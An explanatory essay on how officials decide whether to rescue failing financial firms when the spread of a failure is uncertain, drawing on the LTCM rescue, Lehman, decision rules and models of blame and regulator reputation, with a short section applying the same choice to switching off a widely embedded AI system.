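# Unknown knock-on effects and the choice to rescue: failing firms and embedded AI systems

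## The emergency choice and what is unknown

When an ordinary business cannot pay its debts, it goes into bankruptcy. An administrator sells what the business owns, the creditors share the proceeds and the customers go elsewhere. Governments often treat a large bank or insurer differently. If such a firm is about to fail, the central bank, finance ministry or deposit insurer may arrange a rescue, meaning public action that keeps the firm operating or protects its creditors from loss. The usual reason is contagion, the spread of one firm's failure to others that would otherwise have survived. American officials gave that reason when they rescued the Chicago bank Continental Illinois in 1984, and officials in many countries have given it since.

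The reason for a rescue rests on a forecast, and officials have only days to make it, sometimes a single weekend. They usually face contagion uncertainty, meaning they don't know how far the failure would spread or how likely each outcome is.

Rappaport and Vrbaski (2025), in *Resolving a Systemic Bank & How to Fund It*, warn that simply liquidating a large bank could interrupt services the economy needs and spread panic. But public support takes money from other uses and encourages banks to take excessive risks because they come to expect help, which economists call moral hazard. In 2023, for example, the US deposit insurer put more than $20 billion of temporary funding into winding up Silicon Valley Bank alone, and the Swiss treasury provided a guarantee of 9 billion francs when UBS took over Credit Suisse.

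Rappaport and Vrbaski compared the rules in ten jurisdictions. All ten allow public money for winding up a failing bank only if the financial system as a whole is at risk and shareholders and creditors bear part of the cost. The legal test in those jurisdictions therefore depends largely on contagion, which is what officials find hardest to judge.

### Two choices and two errors

In its simplest form the decision has two options, and the world can be in one of two states.

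| | The failure would spread | The failure would stay contained |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue the firm | A cascade is avoided, at public expense | Needless rescue: the public pays, and other firms learn to expect help |
| Let it fail | A failure that spreads: sound firms go down with the first | Owners and creditors take the loss, and little else happens |

Officials must decide whether to rescue a firm before they know whether its failure would spread. Two of the four possible outcomes are errors: rescuing a firm needlessly and allowing a failure that spreads. The economist Jean Helwege makes a similar comparison in an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The article argues that a rescue may be justified if it prevents a major downturn, but that the lost efficiency may far outweigh any benefit if officials exaggerated the danger or overrated what the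 rescue could do about it.

A failure that spreads is in the news within days, but a needless rescue is hard to detect because it looks just like a necessary one. In both cases the firm survives and no cascade follows. Helwege adds that no regulator wants to look passive in the face of another depression, so economists do not get to observe what happens when regulators back off. Letting a firm fail does not settle whether a rescue was needed either. In their research survey *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Glasserman and Young (2016) still count it as a puzzle whether the turmoil that followed the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 was caused by it or would have come anyway.

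The table leaves out that spread comes in degrees, that a rescue can fail to stop it, and that there are measures between the two rows, such as keeping a bank's vital services going while winding up the rest. But the basic difficulty remains, because whether an intermediate measure is suitable also depends on conditions that nobody yet knows.

### How one failure reaches other firms

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2023), which brings US financial regulators together, named four channels through which trouble is most likely to spread. The same four appear in guidance that the Council (2026) proposed in March. The Council was still working to finalise that guidance after the second quarter, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). All four channels have counterparts outside finance.

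The simplest channel is direct loss to creditors. If a joiner fits out a restaurant on credit and the restaurant closes before paying, the joiner may be unable to pay the timber merchant. Jacobson and Schedvin (2015), in *Trade Credit and the Propagation of Corporate Failure*, found that suppliers lost significant sums when their customers went bankrupt, and that suppliers with larger losses were more likely to go bankrupt themselves. They infer that both the unpaid bill and the loss of a customer contributed.

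Losses can reach a financial firm before anyone has defaulted. The insurer AIG had sold banks guarantees against losses on pools of mortgages and other assets. Glasserman and Young recount that many of those pools, perhaps most, never lost enough to trigger a payment. But as the pools fell in value, the banks demanded collateral to cover the growing chance of a payment, and those demands brought AIG down.

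Forced sales do damage by lowering prices. When a bank repossesses a house and sells it quickly and cheaply, the neighbours' houses lose value too, even though the neighbours owe the bank nothing. Campbell, Giglio and Pathak (2011) measured this in *Forced Sales and House Prices*, using two decades of sales in Massachusetts. Foreclosed houses sold at an average discount of 27 percent, and a foreclosure 0.05 miles away (about 80 metres) lowered a house's price by about 1 percent. A 1 percent loss is minor for a homeowner, but a small fall in price may force a financial firm that has borrowed most of the money behind its holdings to sell as well. That sale pushes the price down further and may force the next firm to sell.

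A run begins when people cannot tell sound firms from unsound ones. After the Yaohan department store group went bankrupt, thousands of people in Hong Kong rushed to a chain of cake shops with supposed links to it, to use their cake coupons before the shops closed. Then they queued at the Whimsy amusement arcades to exchange prize coupons for toys. Yaohan owned about 29 percent of the arcade company, but a spokesman for the arcades said the company was financially healthy and about to open a new site. The South China Morning Post's *Whimsical fun and games as arcade fans run scared* quotes a customer with more than 20,000 coupons who had seen the crowds at the cake shops and "wanted to play safe".

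That customer had good reason to queue, since it took only an afternoon and staying at home could have meant losing a year's savings in coupons. The city's first cake run was in 1984, at a chain called Maria's. Besseling's *When panic buying at a Hong Kong bakery chain* describes how about 400 bakers worked to meet the demand until the queues vanished and the shops returned to normal business. The rumour was wrong that time, but the chain did go into liquidation during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. The South China Morning Post's *Maria Lee takes the cake for redeeming herself* reports that 90,000 coupons were left almost worthless.

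The economist Gary Gorton sees the panic of 2007 as a run of this kind, by institutions instead of shoppers. US subprime mortgage debt (loans to borrowers with weak credit) stood at about $1.2 trillion, against some $20 trillion in the banking system and its less regulated "shadow" counterpart. In *E-coli, Repo Madness, and the Financial Crisis* (2010), Gorton argues that this was too little to bring down the system by itself, but lenders did not know which of their counterparties held the bad loans, so they stopped lending to firms of every sort. He likens the loans to E. coli, a small amount of which can cause big problems. *What Really Went Wrong* (2010), a Big Questions blog post on Gorton's account, explains that a minor infection somewhere in the beef supply can lead to a panic that ruins the whole beef industry.

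Doubt can spread even between banks that have no dealings with each other and hold different assets. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) uses a theoretical model to show how one bank's failure can weaken depositors' confidence in the regulator and lead them to leave other banks it supervises.

The remaining channel is the loss of a service. When the only bus company in a town stops running, people who never lent it money cannot get to work. The Oversight Council describes this channel as the loss of a service that has no ready substitute at a similar price and quantity. The Single Resolution Board (2018), the European Union's authority for winding up large banks, applies a similar test. A bank's function is critical if outsiders use it and its sudden disruption would probably do them material harm, set off contagion or undermine general confidence.

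A failure usually spreads through several channels at once. Lehman's failure imposed a direct loss on one money-market fund. Investors then ran from other funds, including some that held no Lehman debt, and short-term lending dried up. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025), a literature review, distinguishes between channels that carry a loss from one balance sheet to the next and self-fulfilling dynamics such as runs. With complete records, an official could in principle add up the direct losses, but the records would not show what frightened lenders will do next.

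### Risk, uncertainty and the night of the decision

In 1921 the Chicago economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, a distinction economists still use. Someone who draws a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls faces a risk, because the probabilities are known, and can work out what a bet on red is worth. If the urn holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black, the drawer knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

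If officials knew the probabilities, they could multiply the cost of each outcome by its chance and choose the row of the table with the lower total. A fire insurer does something like this, using records of thousands of fires. Officials have no such record for contagion. In its 2026 proposal, the Oversight Council says financial stability is hard to quantify because the events that matter are rare, people change their behaviour in response to events and policy, and the structure of markets keeps evolving. Rare events leave few cases to count, and changes in the market make old cases a poor guide to the next one. The problem of changing behaviour is the most fundamental, because the probability of a cascade may depend on what officials announce.

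Officials usually have the firm's accounts and a fair idea of its size and borrowing. But on the night they must decide whether to rescue it, they don't know what knock-on effects its failure would have.

Officials deciding whether to rescue a failing firm do not know who is exposed to it. The firm's creditors have creditors of their own, and no single office has a record of the whole chain of contracts. The official inquiry into the American crisis, quoted by Glasserman and Young, found that before Lehman's bankruptcy "there was no way to know who would be owed how much", or when. Regulators also had an incomplete picture of AIG's obligations. In a talk reported by Emory University (2014), Gorton said that academics, regulators and the press were all uninformed because "we had no data telling us". Given time, officials could in principle find out who is exposed, because the signed contracts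 exist.

It is harder to find out how others will react, which depends partly on what they know. Glasserman and Young describe a model by Ricardo Caballero and Alp Simsek in which each bank lends to exactly one other, forming a ring, and one bank faces an unexpected bill. If every bank can see the whole ring, each knows how close it is to that bank and acts accordingly. If no bank knows how close it is, each prepares for the worst position it could be in. If the shock is large enough, they all then rush to sell their risky assets, the price collapses, and more banks fail than would have failed with full information. Glasserman and Young conclude that opacity itself contributes to contagion. Officials are therefore trying to predict the reactions of people who know as little as they do.

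Finally, officials may be unable to tell for days whether the trouble is confined to one firm or general. If the firm's mistakes were its own, the other firms are sound and only contagion can hurt them. If its rivals hold the same bad assets, some of them will fail even if the first firm is saved, so a rescue would not solve the larger problem.

Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without probabilities. Under one of them, maximin, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Much of the argument about rescue depends on whether such a rule is sensible here.

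### The same decision about an AI system

An embedded AI system is one that many organisations use for work they could not quickly do another way. Suppose officials or the system's provider must decide within days whether to withdraw it from all or most of its users. Withdrawing the system corresponds to letting the firm fail, and leaving it on to rescuing the firm. Again, they do not know how far the disruption would spread.

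The loss of a service is the channel that carries over most directly to AI systems. The harm depends on whether users have a backup, such as an older model, another provider or a manual procedure. The Oversight Council notes that a lack of substitutes is more worrying when the remaining providers are exposed to the same risks, which could happen with AI if several models shared a flaw. Doubt about a withdrawn system might also spread to similar systems. Forced sales have no obvious counterpart. The withdrawals of AI systems in 2026 give some evidence of how users cope.

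The parallel fails in one important way. Rescuing a bank costs money and may encourage recklessness, but officials seldom fear that the bank will cause a disaster just by operating next week. They would normally order an emergency shutdown of an AI system because somebody suspects the system itself is dangerous. Leaving it on may therefore also be catastrophic, which adds a second unknown to the decision.

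| | Switch it off | Leave it on |
|---|---|---|
| System safe, users can cope | A short and needless disruption | No harm |
| System safe, users cannot cope | Harm spreads, and nothing is gained | No harm |
| System dangerous, users can cope | The danger ends at small cost | Possible catastrophe |
| System dangerous, users cannot cope | The danger ends, but harm from the withdrawal spreads | Possible catastrophe |

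In the bottom row both options may turn out very badly, so caution does not automatically favour either. The two cases also differ in which option requires action. Officials must step in to save a failing firm, whereas an AI system keeps running unless someone orders it shut down.

The debate over rescuing failing firms is older than the one over embedded AI systems. One position is that rescue is the prudent choice when nobody can put a limit on the damage. Another is that officials rescue firms mainly because they would be blamed for a collapse and because those who gain from a rescue have influence. A third is that precaution, applied to both options, also counts against rescue, since a rescue can lead to a larger failure later.

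## The case for rescue when the damage cannot be bounded

In September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the arm of the US central bank that deals with Wall Street, arranged the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund over which it had no authority. Hedge funds are private investment partnerships for the wealthy, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue*, the public normally has no reason to care whether one survives. But LTCM had borrowed so heavily that officials thought its failure might harm the wider economy. About a week after the rescue, they had to justify it to Congress.

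### Long-Term Capital Management

LTCM's traders looked for prices that had moved away from their usual relation to each other. If company bonds paid unusually high interest compared with US government bonds, the fund bought company bonds, bet against government bonds and made money when the gap closed. It did this mostly with borrowed money. James Leach, chairman of the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, said at the hearing recorded in *Hedge Fund Operations* (1998) that the partners had $4.7 billion of capital behind investments of $129 billion at the end of 1997.

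On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying its debts. Frightened investors around the world moved into US government bonds, and the gaps that LTCM had bet on widened instead of closing. By the end of August the fund had lost 52 percent of its January capital. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, put the loss by September at almost 90 percent.

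McDonough (1998), then president of the New York Fed, described the rescue to the committee. On Friday 18 September he telephoned senior people on Wall Street to ask about the markets, and all of them brought up LTCM unprompted. On Sunday a team from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited the fund and found that its positions were much larger than other traders imagined. On Tuesday the New York Fed called in three firms that knew the fund well, Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan. The three firms brought in the Swiss bank UBS and drew up a plan for LTCM's creditors to take it over together. By Wednesday evening, in talks hosted by the New York Fed, 14 firms had agreed. They put in about $3.5 billion and left the old owners a tenth of the fund, according to *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management* by the Fed's chairman, Greenspan (1998).

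Losses to LTCM's creditors were not the main worry. The fund dealt with more than 75 firms, and McDonough thought they might have lost between $3 billion and $5 billion in a sudden collapse. He called that manageable and told the committee that in normal markets he would have let them take the loss.

McDonough was more afraid of what a rush to get out by LTCM's counterparties would do to others. If dozens of firms had tried to close out hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts at once, prices would have moved sharply against investors who had never dealt with LTCM. Nobody would have known how far prices would go, and some credit markets might have stopped working for a day or longer. Lenders would then have pulled back from all but the safest borrowers, and ordinary businesses would have paid more for credit. McDonough stressed that he might have judged differently if the Russian default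 had not recently given markets the same kind of shock. Greenspan wrote that the fund's troubles "might scarcely have caused a ripple" 18 months earlier.

Both men put the chance of disaster below even. Greenspan told the committee he guessed that the probability, had the Fed done nothing, was "significantly below 50 percent, but still large enough to be worrisome". McDonough called the danger "a long way from a sure thing, or even 50–50". In his written testimony Greenspan said a central bank should get involved only if there was a "substantial probability" of severe, widespread and prolonged disruption, so by "substantial" he must have meant well below half. Neither man said how low the probability would have had to be for them to stay out.

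Their case was easier to make because the rescue used no public money. A possible drawback was moral hazard, which McDonough conceded the intervention had increased. Greenspan doubted that it had done so to any material degree.

Leach questioned whether the alternative to a rescue was a chaotic collapse. On the Wednesday morning another group of investors had offered to buy the portfolio, and the fund's managers had let the offer lapse. McDonough replied that he had suspended the creditors' meeting to give that offer a chance and had advised the managers to take it. Leach still said the New York Fed had been "held hostage to their judgment".

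### Policy as insurance

Five years later, Greenspan (2004) turned this reasoning into a general principle in *Risk and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, a lecture to American economists. He described central banking as risk management, in which officials consider the whole range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. Sometimes, he said, they should insure against an especially bad outcome even though they don't expect it.

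His example also came from the autumn of 1998. The Fed cut interest rates after the Russian default, although it thought the economy was growing satisfactorily and would probably continue to do so without a cut. The most likely result of cutting was somewhat higher inflation. But officials also saw a small chance that the default would severely disrupt financial markets, and this looked like the bigger threat when they multiplied the chance by the damage. Buying fire insurance is sensible for the same reason, even though the house will probably not burn down.

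Greenspan also gave a version of the argument that depends less on probabilities. Suppose policy A works best if the officials' model of the economy is correct, but does serious harm if the model is wrong. Policy B works slightly less well if the model is correct, but does little harm if it is wrong. An official who doubts the model may reasonably choose B. Letting a failing firm collapse is policy A and rescuing it is policy B, provided that a mistaken rescue does little harm.

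Insuring against rare events is worthwhile only if the drawbacks are reasonable. In a speech in BIS Review (2004), the Fed governor Donald Kohn argued that these drawbacks had shrunk, because in a favourable economic climate the Fed could miss its targets for a while without people coming to expect more inflation. He added that rare events, especially financial ones, might be doing more damage than before even if they were no more likely.

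One weakness in the comparison with insurance is that a central bank, unlike a fire insurer, may never find out that it has misjudged the odds. Greenspan called his method Bayesian, meaning that officials with no record of past cases use their best judgement of the probabilities and revise it as evidence comes in. He admitted that they can quantify only a limited number of risks with any confidence and may not even know the full range of outcomes.

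### Deciding in the fog

Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor as chairman, had already taken the same view. He said in December 2004, in a remark collected by the research firm Wrightson, that policymakers in practice worry about fairly unlikely threats to their objectives as well as the average outcome. He had to act on this view in the crisis that began in 2007, together with Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed and later became Treasury secretary. Helliker (2025) quotes Geithner as recalling having to make "monumental decisions in a fog of uncertainty" when every option looked dismal.

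Geithner (2019), in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis*, describes the thinking behind those decisions. In early 2008 the Fed did not know how large the losses would be or who would bear them, partly because it supervised only some of the firms and partly because the losses depended on a recession whose depth nobody could predict. He and his colleagues weighed the risk that doing too much too soon would prop up firms that ought to fail and encourage others to be reckless against the risk that doing too little would let the run grow until they could no longer stop it.

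Geithner and Bernanke gave more weight to the danger of doing too little. Geithner argues that a typical crisis starts slowly and can then speed up dramatically, and that support does not work if it arrives once a run has momentum. Officials who wait for better evidence may therefore get it too late to use it. The two men used the Fed's emergency powers in increasingly novel ways, though they realised this might hide how bad things were and make it easier for Congress to delay.

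Geithner advised waiting at first and intervening once there is a panic. In Big Think's *Timothy Geithner on Crisis Timing* he says it is very hard early on to tell a contained shock from the start of a panic, and that it makes sense to let the fire burn for a while. CFA Institute's *Timothy Geithner the Financial Crisis 10 Years Later* (2018) reports him telling an audience that once a panic has begun, officials should concentrate on removing the extreme bad outcomes, which often means spending a great deal of money to reassure people. In 2009, while promoting a plan to buy up to $1 trillion of bad assets from banks, he said the great risk was doing too little, ABC7 New York reported.

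This advice is sensible if officials know which stage the crisis has reached, but that depends on whether the trouble is about to spread, which they cannot tell.

### How uncertainty can itself spread a failure

Traders and depositors are also uncertain about the knock-on effects, and their attempts to protect themselves can spread a failure, as in Caballero and Simsek's model of a ring of banks. Two other theoretical papers show further ways this can happen. Both assume that people who cannot settle on a single probability act on whichever plausible one is worst for them.

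*Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode* (Caballero and Krishnamurthy, 2008) models traders who may suddenly need cash. A first wave of trouble may hit half of them, and a second, less likely wave may hit the other half. Everyone knows how likely each wave is, but the traders don't know which one would hit them. If cash is scarce, traders hit by the second wave are worse off because less cash is left.

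The paper illustrates this with the trading desks of an investment bank in 1998. To use invented numbers, suppose two desks each put 50 into a shared pool. They agree that the first to get into trouble can draw 70, leaving 30 for the other, because trouble at one desk is more likely than trouble at both. Then Russia defaults. Neither desk deals in Russian bonds, and neither is more likely to need money than before, but each starts to worry that the other will get to the pool first, even though they can't both come second. Each therefore insists on keeping its own 50. Now a desk in trouble can draw only 50, and if the other desk stays healthy, the other 50 goes unused.

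A central bank can help by promising to provide cash if a second wave comes. The desks then have less reason to hoard and can release more cash for the first wave. In the model, each dollar the central bank promises leads private firms to free up a comparable amount, and the central bank seldom has to pay because second waves are rare. It doesn't need to know which desk will get into trouble first, since it cares only about the total. Caballero and Krishnamurthy interpret the LTCM rescue this way. They think it mattered less for its effect on the fund than as a signal that the Fed would step in if things got worse.

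The model supports rescue less than it first seems to. It assumes that the central bank knows how likely each wave is, which officials facing contagion uncertainty do not. The promise of help is also useful only if the central bank reserves it for extreme cases. Caballero and Krishnamurthy find that helping too often makes the traders' mistakes worse. This supports promising to step in late in a crisis more than routinely saving the first firm to fail.

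*Uncertainty Aversion and Systemic Risk* (Dicks and Fulghieri, 2018) gives another reason why fear can spread between unconnected banks. In the paper's model, depositors keep money in two banks that make different kinds of loans, and they are unsure how the economy will affect each kind.

An investor owns shares in an umbrella shop and an ice-cream stand and has no idea whether the summer will be wet or dry. No summer would be terrible for both businesses, so the investor can be fairly relaxed. Then the ice-cream stand closes because its freezer has broken. The investor's income now depends on the umbrella shop alone, so the investor fears a dry summer and becomes more pessimistic about the shop, despite learning nothing new about it.

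In this model, bad news about one bank makes depositors more pessimistic about the other, and if they become pessimistic enough, they withdraw from both. Their aversion to uncertainty makes them slower to run on a single bank, but when they do run, the run spreads through the system.

Dicks and Fulghieri conclude that when uncertainty is low, the central bank needs to support only the bank in trouble. When uncertainty is higher, it may also have to support banks that the original bad news did not affect. When uncertainty is very high, banks stop lending altogether, and extra cash from the central bank does not restart lending.

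The arguments in both papers depend on people acting on the worst plausible probability. Dicks and Fulghieri cite many experiments in which people avoided bets with unknown odds. Caballero and Krishnamurthy point to the hedge fund Amaranth, which reported large losses in 2006 but hardly disturbed the markets. By then lenders understood the risks of hedge funds, whereas in 1998 such funds were still a novelty. The experiments and the Amaranth case are reasonable evidence that unfamiliar trouble frightens people more than familiar trouble, but officials can't use this evidence to predict how far the fear will spread next time.

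### A worked example

The case for rescue depends heavily on how likely the failure is to spread. Suppose a rescue costs 10 units and always works. Letting the firm fail costs 2 units if the failure stays contained and 200 if it spreads.

| | Cost if contained | Cost if it would spread | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Let it fail | 2 | 200 | 200 | 190 |

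If *p* is the probability of spread, the expected cost of letting the firm fail is 2(1 − *p*) + 200*p*, or 2 + 198*p*. That equals the cost of a rescue when *p* is 8/198, or about 4 percent. Above this break-even probability, rescue is cheaper on average. Greenspan's admission that the danger in 1998 was well below 50 percent therefore does little to weaken his argument. With these costs and a probability of 20 percent, letting the firm fail would have an expected cost of about 42.

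The break-even probability falls as the possible damage grows. If a failure that spreads costs 2,000 instead of 200, the break-even probability is about 0.4 percent, and at 20,000 it is about 0.04 percent. If officials cannot put a limit on the damage, they cannot name a probability low enough to justify allowing the failure. This is the strongest form of the argument for rescue, but it holds only if the cost of a rescue has a limit.

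Officials who won't put a number on *p* at all can use maximin, which compares only the worst cost of each option. The worst cost of a rescue is 10 and the worst cost of failure is 200, so maximin favours rescue. But maximin is a poor guide for anyone who has to pay for the rescue, because it would still favour rescue if the rescue cost 199 and the chance of spread were one in a million.

Minimax regret is less extreme. Regret is the difference between what officials paid and what they would have paid had they known the truth. A needless rescue costs 10 when failure would have cost 2, so the regret is 8. A failure that spreads costs 200 when a rescue would have cost 10, so the regret is 190. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret. That is again rescue, as long as it costs less than 101. With two options and two states of the world, the rule gives the same answer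 as assuming that spread and containment are equally likely. Greenspan and McDonough both thought that assumption was too pessimistic for LTCM.

Officials often know the probability only roughly. Suppose they are confident that it lies between 1 and 10 percent but cannot narrow it further. The expected cost of letting the firm fail is then between about 4 and 22, a range that includes the cost of rescue, 10. An official who acts on the worst plausible probability, like the depositors in Dicks and Fulghieri's model, rescues the firm because 22 is more than 10, while one who acts on the best lets it fail because 4 is less than 10.

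Better evidence can change the cautious official's mind. If it narrows the range to between 1 and 3 percent, failure costs at most about 8 on average, and even an official who assumes the highest plausible probability should let the firm fail. Such evidence would make no difference under maximin. The cautious case for rescue is therefore only as strong as the estimate of the upper end of the range, which needs a basis other than fear.

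### Keeping the choice open

The rescuers' other main argument is that a rescue is easier to reverse than a failure. Officials can close a rescued firm next month, but they can seldom restore one that has failed, because its trading partners have ended their contracts and its customers and staff have gone elsewhere.

Greenspan told the House committee that no institution was too big to fail, but that some were "too-big-to-liquidate-quickly". The LTCM rescue followed this idea. The new owners committed their money for three years so that they could sell the positions gradually. McDonough said that a commitment of only a month or two would have produced a fire sale "on the installment plan". Geithner writes that the Fed could lend to an institution close to failure to allow time for an orderly liquidation, as long as the loan was adequately secured.

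He used a similar argument about interest rates at a Fed meeting in 2008, in a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Ryan Avent on Tim Geithner*. He said that if the Fed prevented a dangerous downward spiral, it could deal with any resulting inflation afterwards. He was much less sure that it could repair the damage if it failed to prevent one.

The example can show the value of keeping the choice open. Suppose officials can keep the firm going for a week at a cost of 1, and by the end of the week they will know whether its failure would spread. If it would not, they let the firm fail at a cost of 2, and if it would, they complete the rescue at a cost of 10. When the chance of spread is 4 percent, the expected cost is 1 + 0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 10, or about 3.3, compared with 10 for rescuing the firm at once and an average of about 10 for letting it fail at once.

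Officials need only a rough estimate of the probability for this to work. Waiting costs less than either immediate choice whenever the chance of spread is between about 0.5 and 87.5 percent. If officials know only that the chance lies between 1 and 10 percent, waiting costs between 3.1 and 3.8. This is a better argument for temporary support than any of the rules for choosing without probabilities, because officials don't have to assume the worst.

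The case for a week of support depends on the week producing useful information, though the information need not be certain. If the chance of spread is 4 percent, the week is worth paying for as long as it has at least a 13 percent chance of settling whether the failure would spread. But a week of support is unlikely to show officials how other lenders would react to the firm's failure, because the support prevents that failure.

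The cost of waiting also has to stay low. Creditors may use the week to withdraw their money, leaving the public with losses that the creditors would otherwise have borne. At a 4 percent chance of spread, waiting stops being worthwhile once the support costs more than about 7.6. The calculation also assumes that the danger doesn't grow during the week, that other firms don't come to expect support too, and that failure is final, which is less true if another firm can quickly take over the useful parts of the business.

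Finally, officials must be willing to close the firm if they learn that its failure would stay contained. If they always go on to a full rescue, they pay 11 regardless of what they learn, which is more than rescuing the firm on the first day would have cost.

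## The case that blame and interest drive rescue

James Leach told the October 1998 hearing of the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services that the hedge fund LTCM had put the Federal Reserve in a "Catch 22". If the Fed had let the fund collapse, critics could have said the Fed "abdicated leadership" on a matter affecting the finances of millions of ordinary citizens. By stepping in, the Fed preserved a firm that a free market would normally have let fail.

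On this view, officials rescue firms because a failure would hurt the officials themselves. They may be criticized either way, but blame for a failure that spreads is much more dangerous to them than blame for a needless rescue. The public can name the person who could have stopped the failure, whereas an official who orders a needless rescue can take credit for the calm that follows. Officials need not be corrupt, or even aware of this motive, since anyone who would be blamed for a cascade has an incentive to believe warnings of one.

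In the earlier example, a rescue costs 10 units and a failure costs 2, or 200 if it spreads, so a rescue breaks even when the chance of spread is about 4 percent. Now suppose an official expects no penalty for a needless rescue, but weighs the career damage from a failure that spreads as heavily as another 600 units of public cost. The official's break-even probability falls to 8/798, or about 1 percent. When the chance of spread is between 1 and 4 percent, a rescue protects the official but costs the public more than it is expected to save.

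*To bail out or not to bail out systemically relevant financial institutions* (Fuhrer, 2012) derives a similar result from attitudes to risk. In its model, the government can pay a fixed sum for a rescue or accept a gamble that costs nothing if no crisis comes and a great deal if one does. People who dislike risk will pay more to avoid a gamble than it would cost them on average. If policymakers dislike risk more than the public does, perhaps because a crisis would lose them the next election, they will pay for some rescues that the public would turn down.

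If a rescue costs 10 and a crisis costs 200, the exponential utility function that Fuhrer uses gives a break-even probability of (e^(10*c*) − 1)/(e^(200*c*) − 1), where *c* measures the dislike of risk. This probability is 5 percent for someone who doesn't mind risk, about 1.6 percent when *c* is 0.01 and about 0.4 percent when it is 0.02. Modest differences in caution can therefore produce many extra rescues. But Fuhrer assumes without testing that policymakers are more cautious than the public.

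Interest, like blame, favors rescue. Liu and Ngo (2013), in *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure*, point out that the cost of keeping a bad bank open is spread thinly across all taxpayers, while the benefits go to its owners, staff, uninsured depositors and some of its borrowers, who therefore have strong reason to lobby. Their best-known example is Lincoln Savings and Loan. In 1987, five US senators who had received $1.3 million in political contributions from its chairman, Charles Keating, intervened in a federal investigation of the firm. Lincoln collapsed two years later and cost the government more than $3 billion.

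Personal ties can matter even without contributions. At the 1998 hearing, Representative John LaFalce noted that prominent former Fed officials were partners in LTCM or worked for its lenders, and that senior officers of some lenders had personally invested in the fund. He asked whether these ties should worry Congress but did not allege that they had affected the Fed's decision.

### Blame for acting and for standing by

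Psychologists have found that people judge a decision partly by how it turned out, which they call outcome bias. In an experiment that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, students rated a surgeon's decision to perform a risky heart operation. All of them learned the same odds, but they rated the decision worse if the patient had died. An official who correctly judges that a firm's failure has a 2 percent chance of spreading, and lets the firm fail, can likewise expect people to think worse of that decision if the failure spreads.

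Outcome bias alone would make officials afraid of any choice that might turn out badly. It favours rescue only because a rescue's bad outcome is hard to see.

A second bias seems to have the opposite effect. People tend to blame someone more for causing harm than for allowing equal harm by doing nothing. In one story that Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron used in 1991, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet when his opponent orders it. Many readers judged the recommendation worse, although he wanted to make his opponent ill both times.

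This omission bias is a problem for the view that fear of blame explains rescues. To rescue a firm, officials must find money, call meetings and sign papers, but they can let it fail by doing nothing. If people blame acts more than omissions, fear of blame should make officials too slow to rescue firms.

The usual answer is that officials have a duty to prevent a collapse. A lifeguard who doesn't try to save a drowning swimmer will be blamed, even if other bathers who fail to help may not be. If the public regards the central bank as a lifeguard, the bank has to answer for choosing to do nothing. Leach's phrase about abdicating leadership fits this well, since only someone who holds a position can abdicate it.

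The duty need not be legal. Morrison and White cite Edward Kane's account of a deposit insurance fund in Ohio that the State rescued. Many people wrongly believed that the State guaranteed the fund. Kane argues that the State paid anyway because its regulators had failed and the public held it responsible for the losses.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that circumstances can make inaction look worse. In a 2002 study, Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues asked people about football coaches whose teams had just lost. Participants expected a coach who fielded the same team and lost again to feel more regret than one who changed the team and lost again. People seem to expect whoever is in charge to act after bad news. However, the experiment measured expected regret, and blame by an angry public may work differently.

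If duty explains rescues, officials who let a firm fail should defend themselves by saying they had no power to save it. Ben Bernanke and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said this about Lehman Brothers. But they would also have said it if it were simply true, so their defense is only weak evidence for the duty explanation.

Lehman poses another problem for the theory, because officials had good reason to expect blame for its collapse and still did not save it. One could reply that they had already faced months of criticism for helping to save the investment bank Bear Stearns. Rescues do attract blame. When the Fed's vice chairman went to the Senate about aid to the insurer AIG in March 2009, Senator Jim Bunning promised him "the biggest 'no' you ever got", PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reported. But if fear of blame can explain both a rescue and a refusal, it predicts very little unless we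 can tell in advance which kind of blame officials will fear more.

### Regulators with reputations

Two models show how a regulator's concern for reputation can keep a bad bank open. In the first, published by Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor in 1993, the public does not know how well the regulator supervises banks. It takes a closure as evidence of poor supervision, because good supervisors have fewer banks go wrong. The regulator discovers that a bank is in trouble before the public does. Closing it promptly would save taxpayers money but would also expose a failure of supervision, so a regulator who cares about a future career waits and hopes that the bank recovers.

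Suppose 5 percent of banks are unsound under a skilled regulator and 20 percent under an unskilled one, and the public thinks the regulator is equally likely to be either. When the regulator closes an unsound bank, the public should lower its estimate of the chance that the regulator is skilled from 50 percent to 5/(5 + 20), or 20 percent. The regulator can avoid that damage to its reputation, at least for a while, by keeping the bank open.

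In Boot and Thakor's model, the delay benefits only the regulator. In *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014), they noted that regulators now have more ways to deal with a distressed bank, which makes it more complicated to limit the conflict between regulators' interests and taxpayers' interests.

Morrison and White start from the same loss of reputation but consider how it affects other banks. In the example, depositors at first expect 12.5 percent of banks to be unsound, the average of 5 and 20. After the closure they expect 17 percent. If they withdraw their money whenever they expect more than 15 percent to be unsound, one closure sets off a run on banks that share only a regulator with the closed one. A regulator who cares only about the public may then have good reason to hide the trouble.

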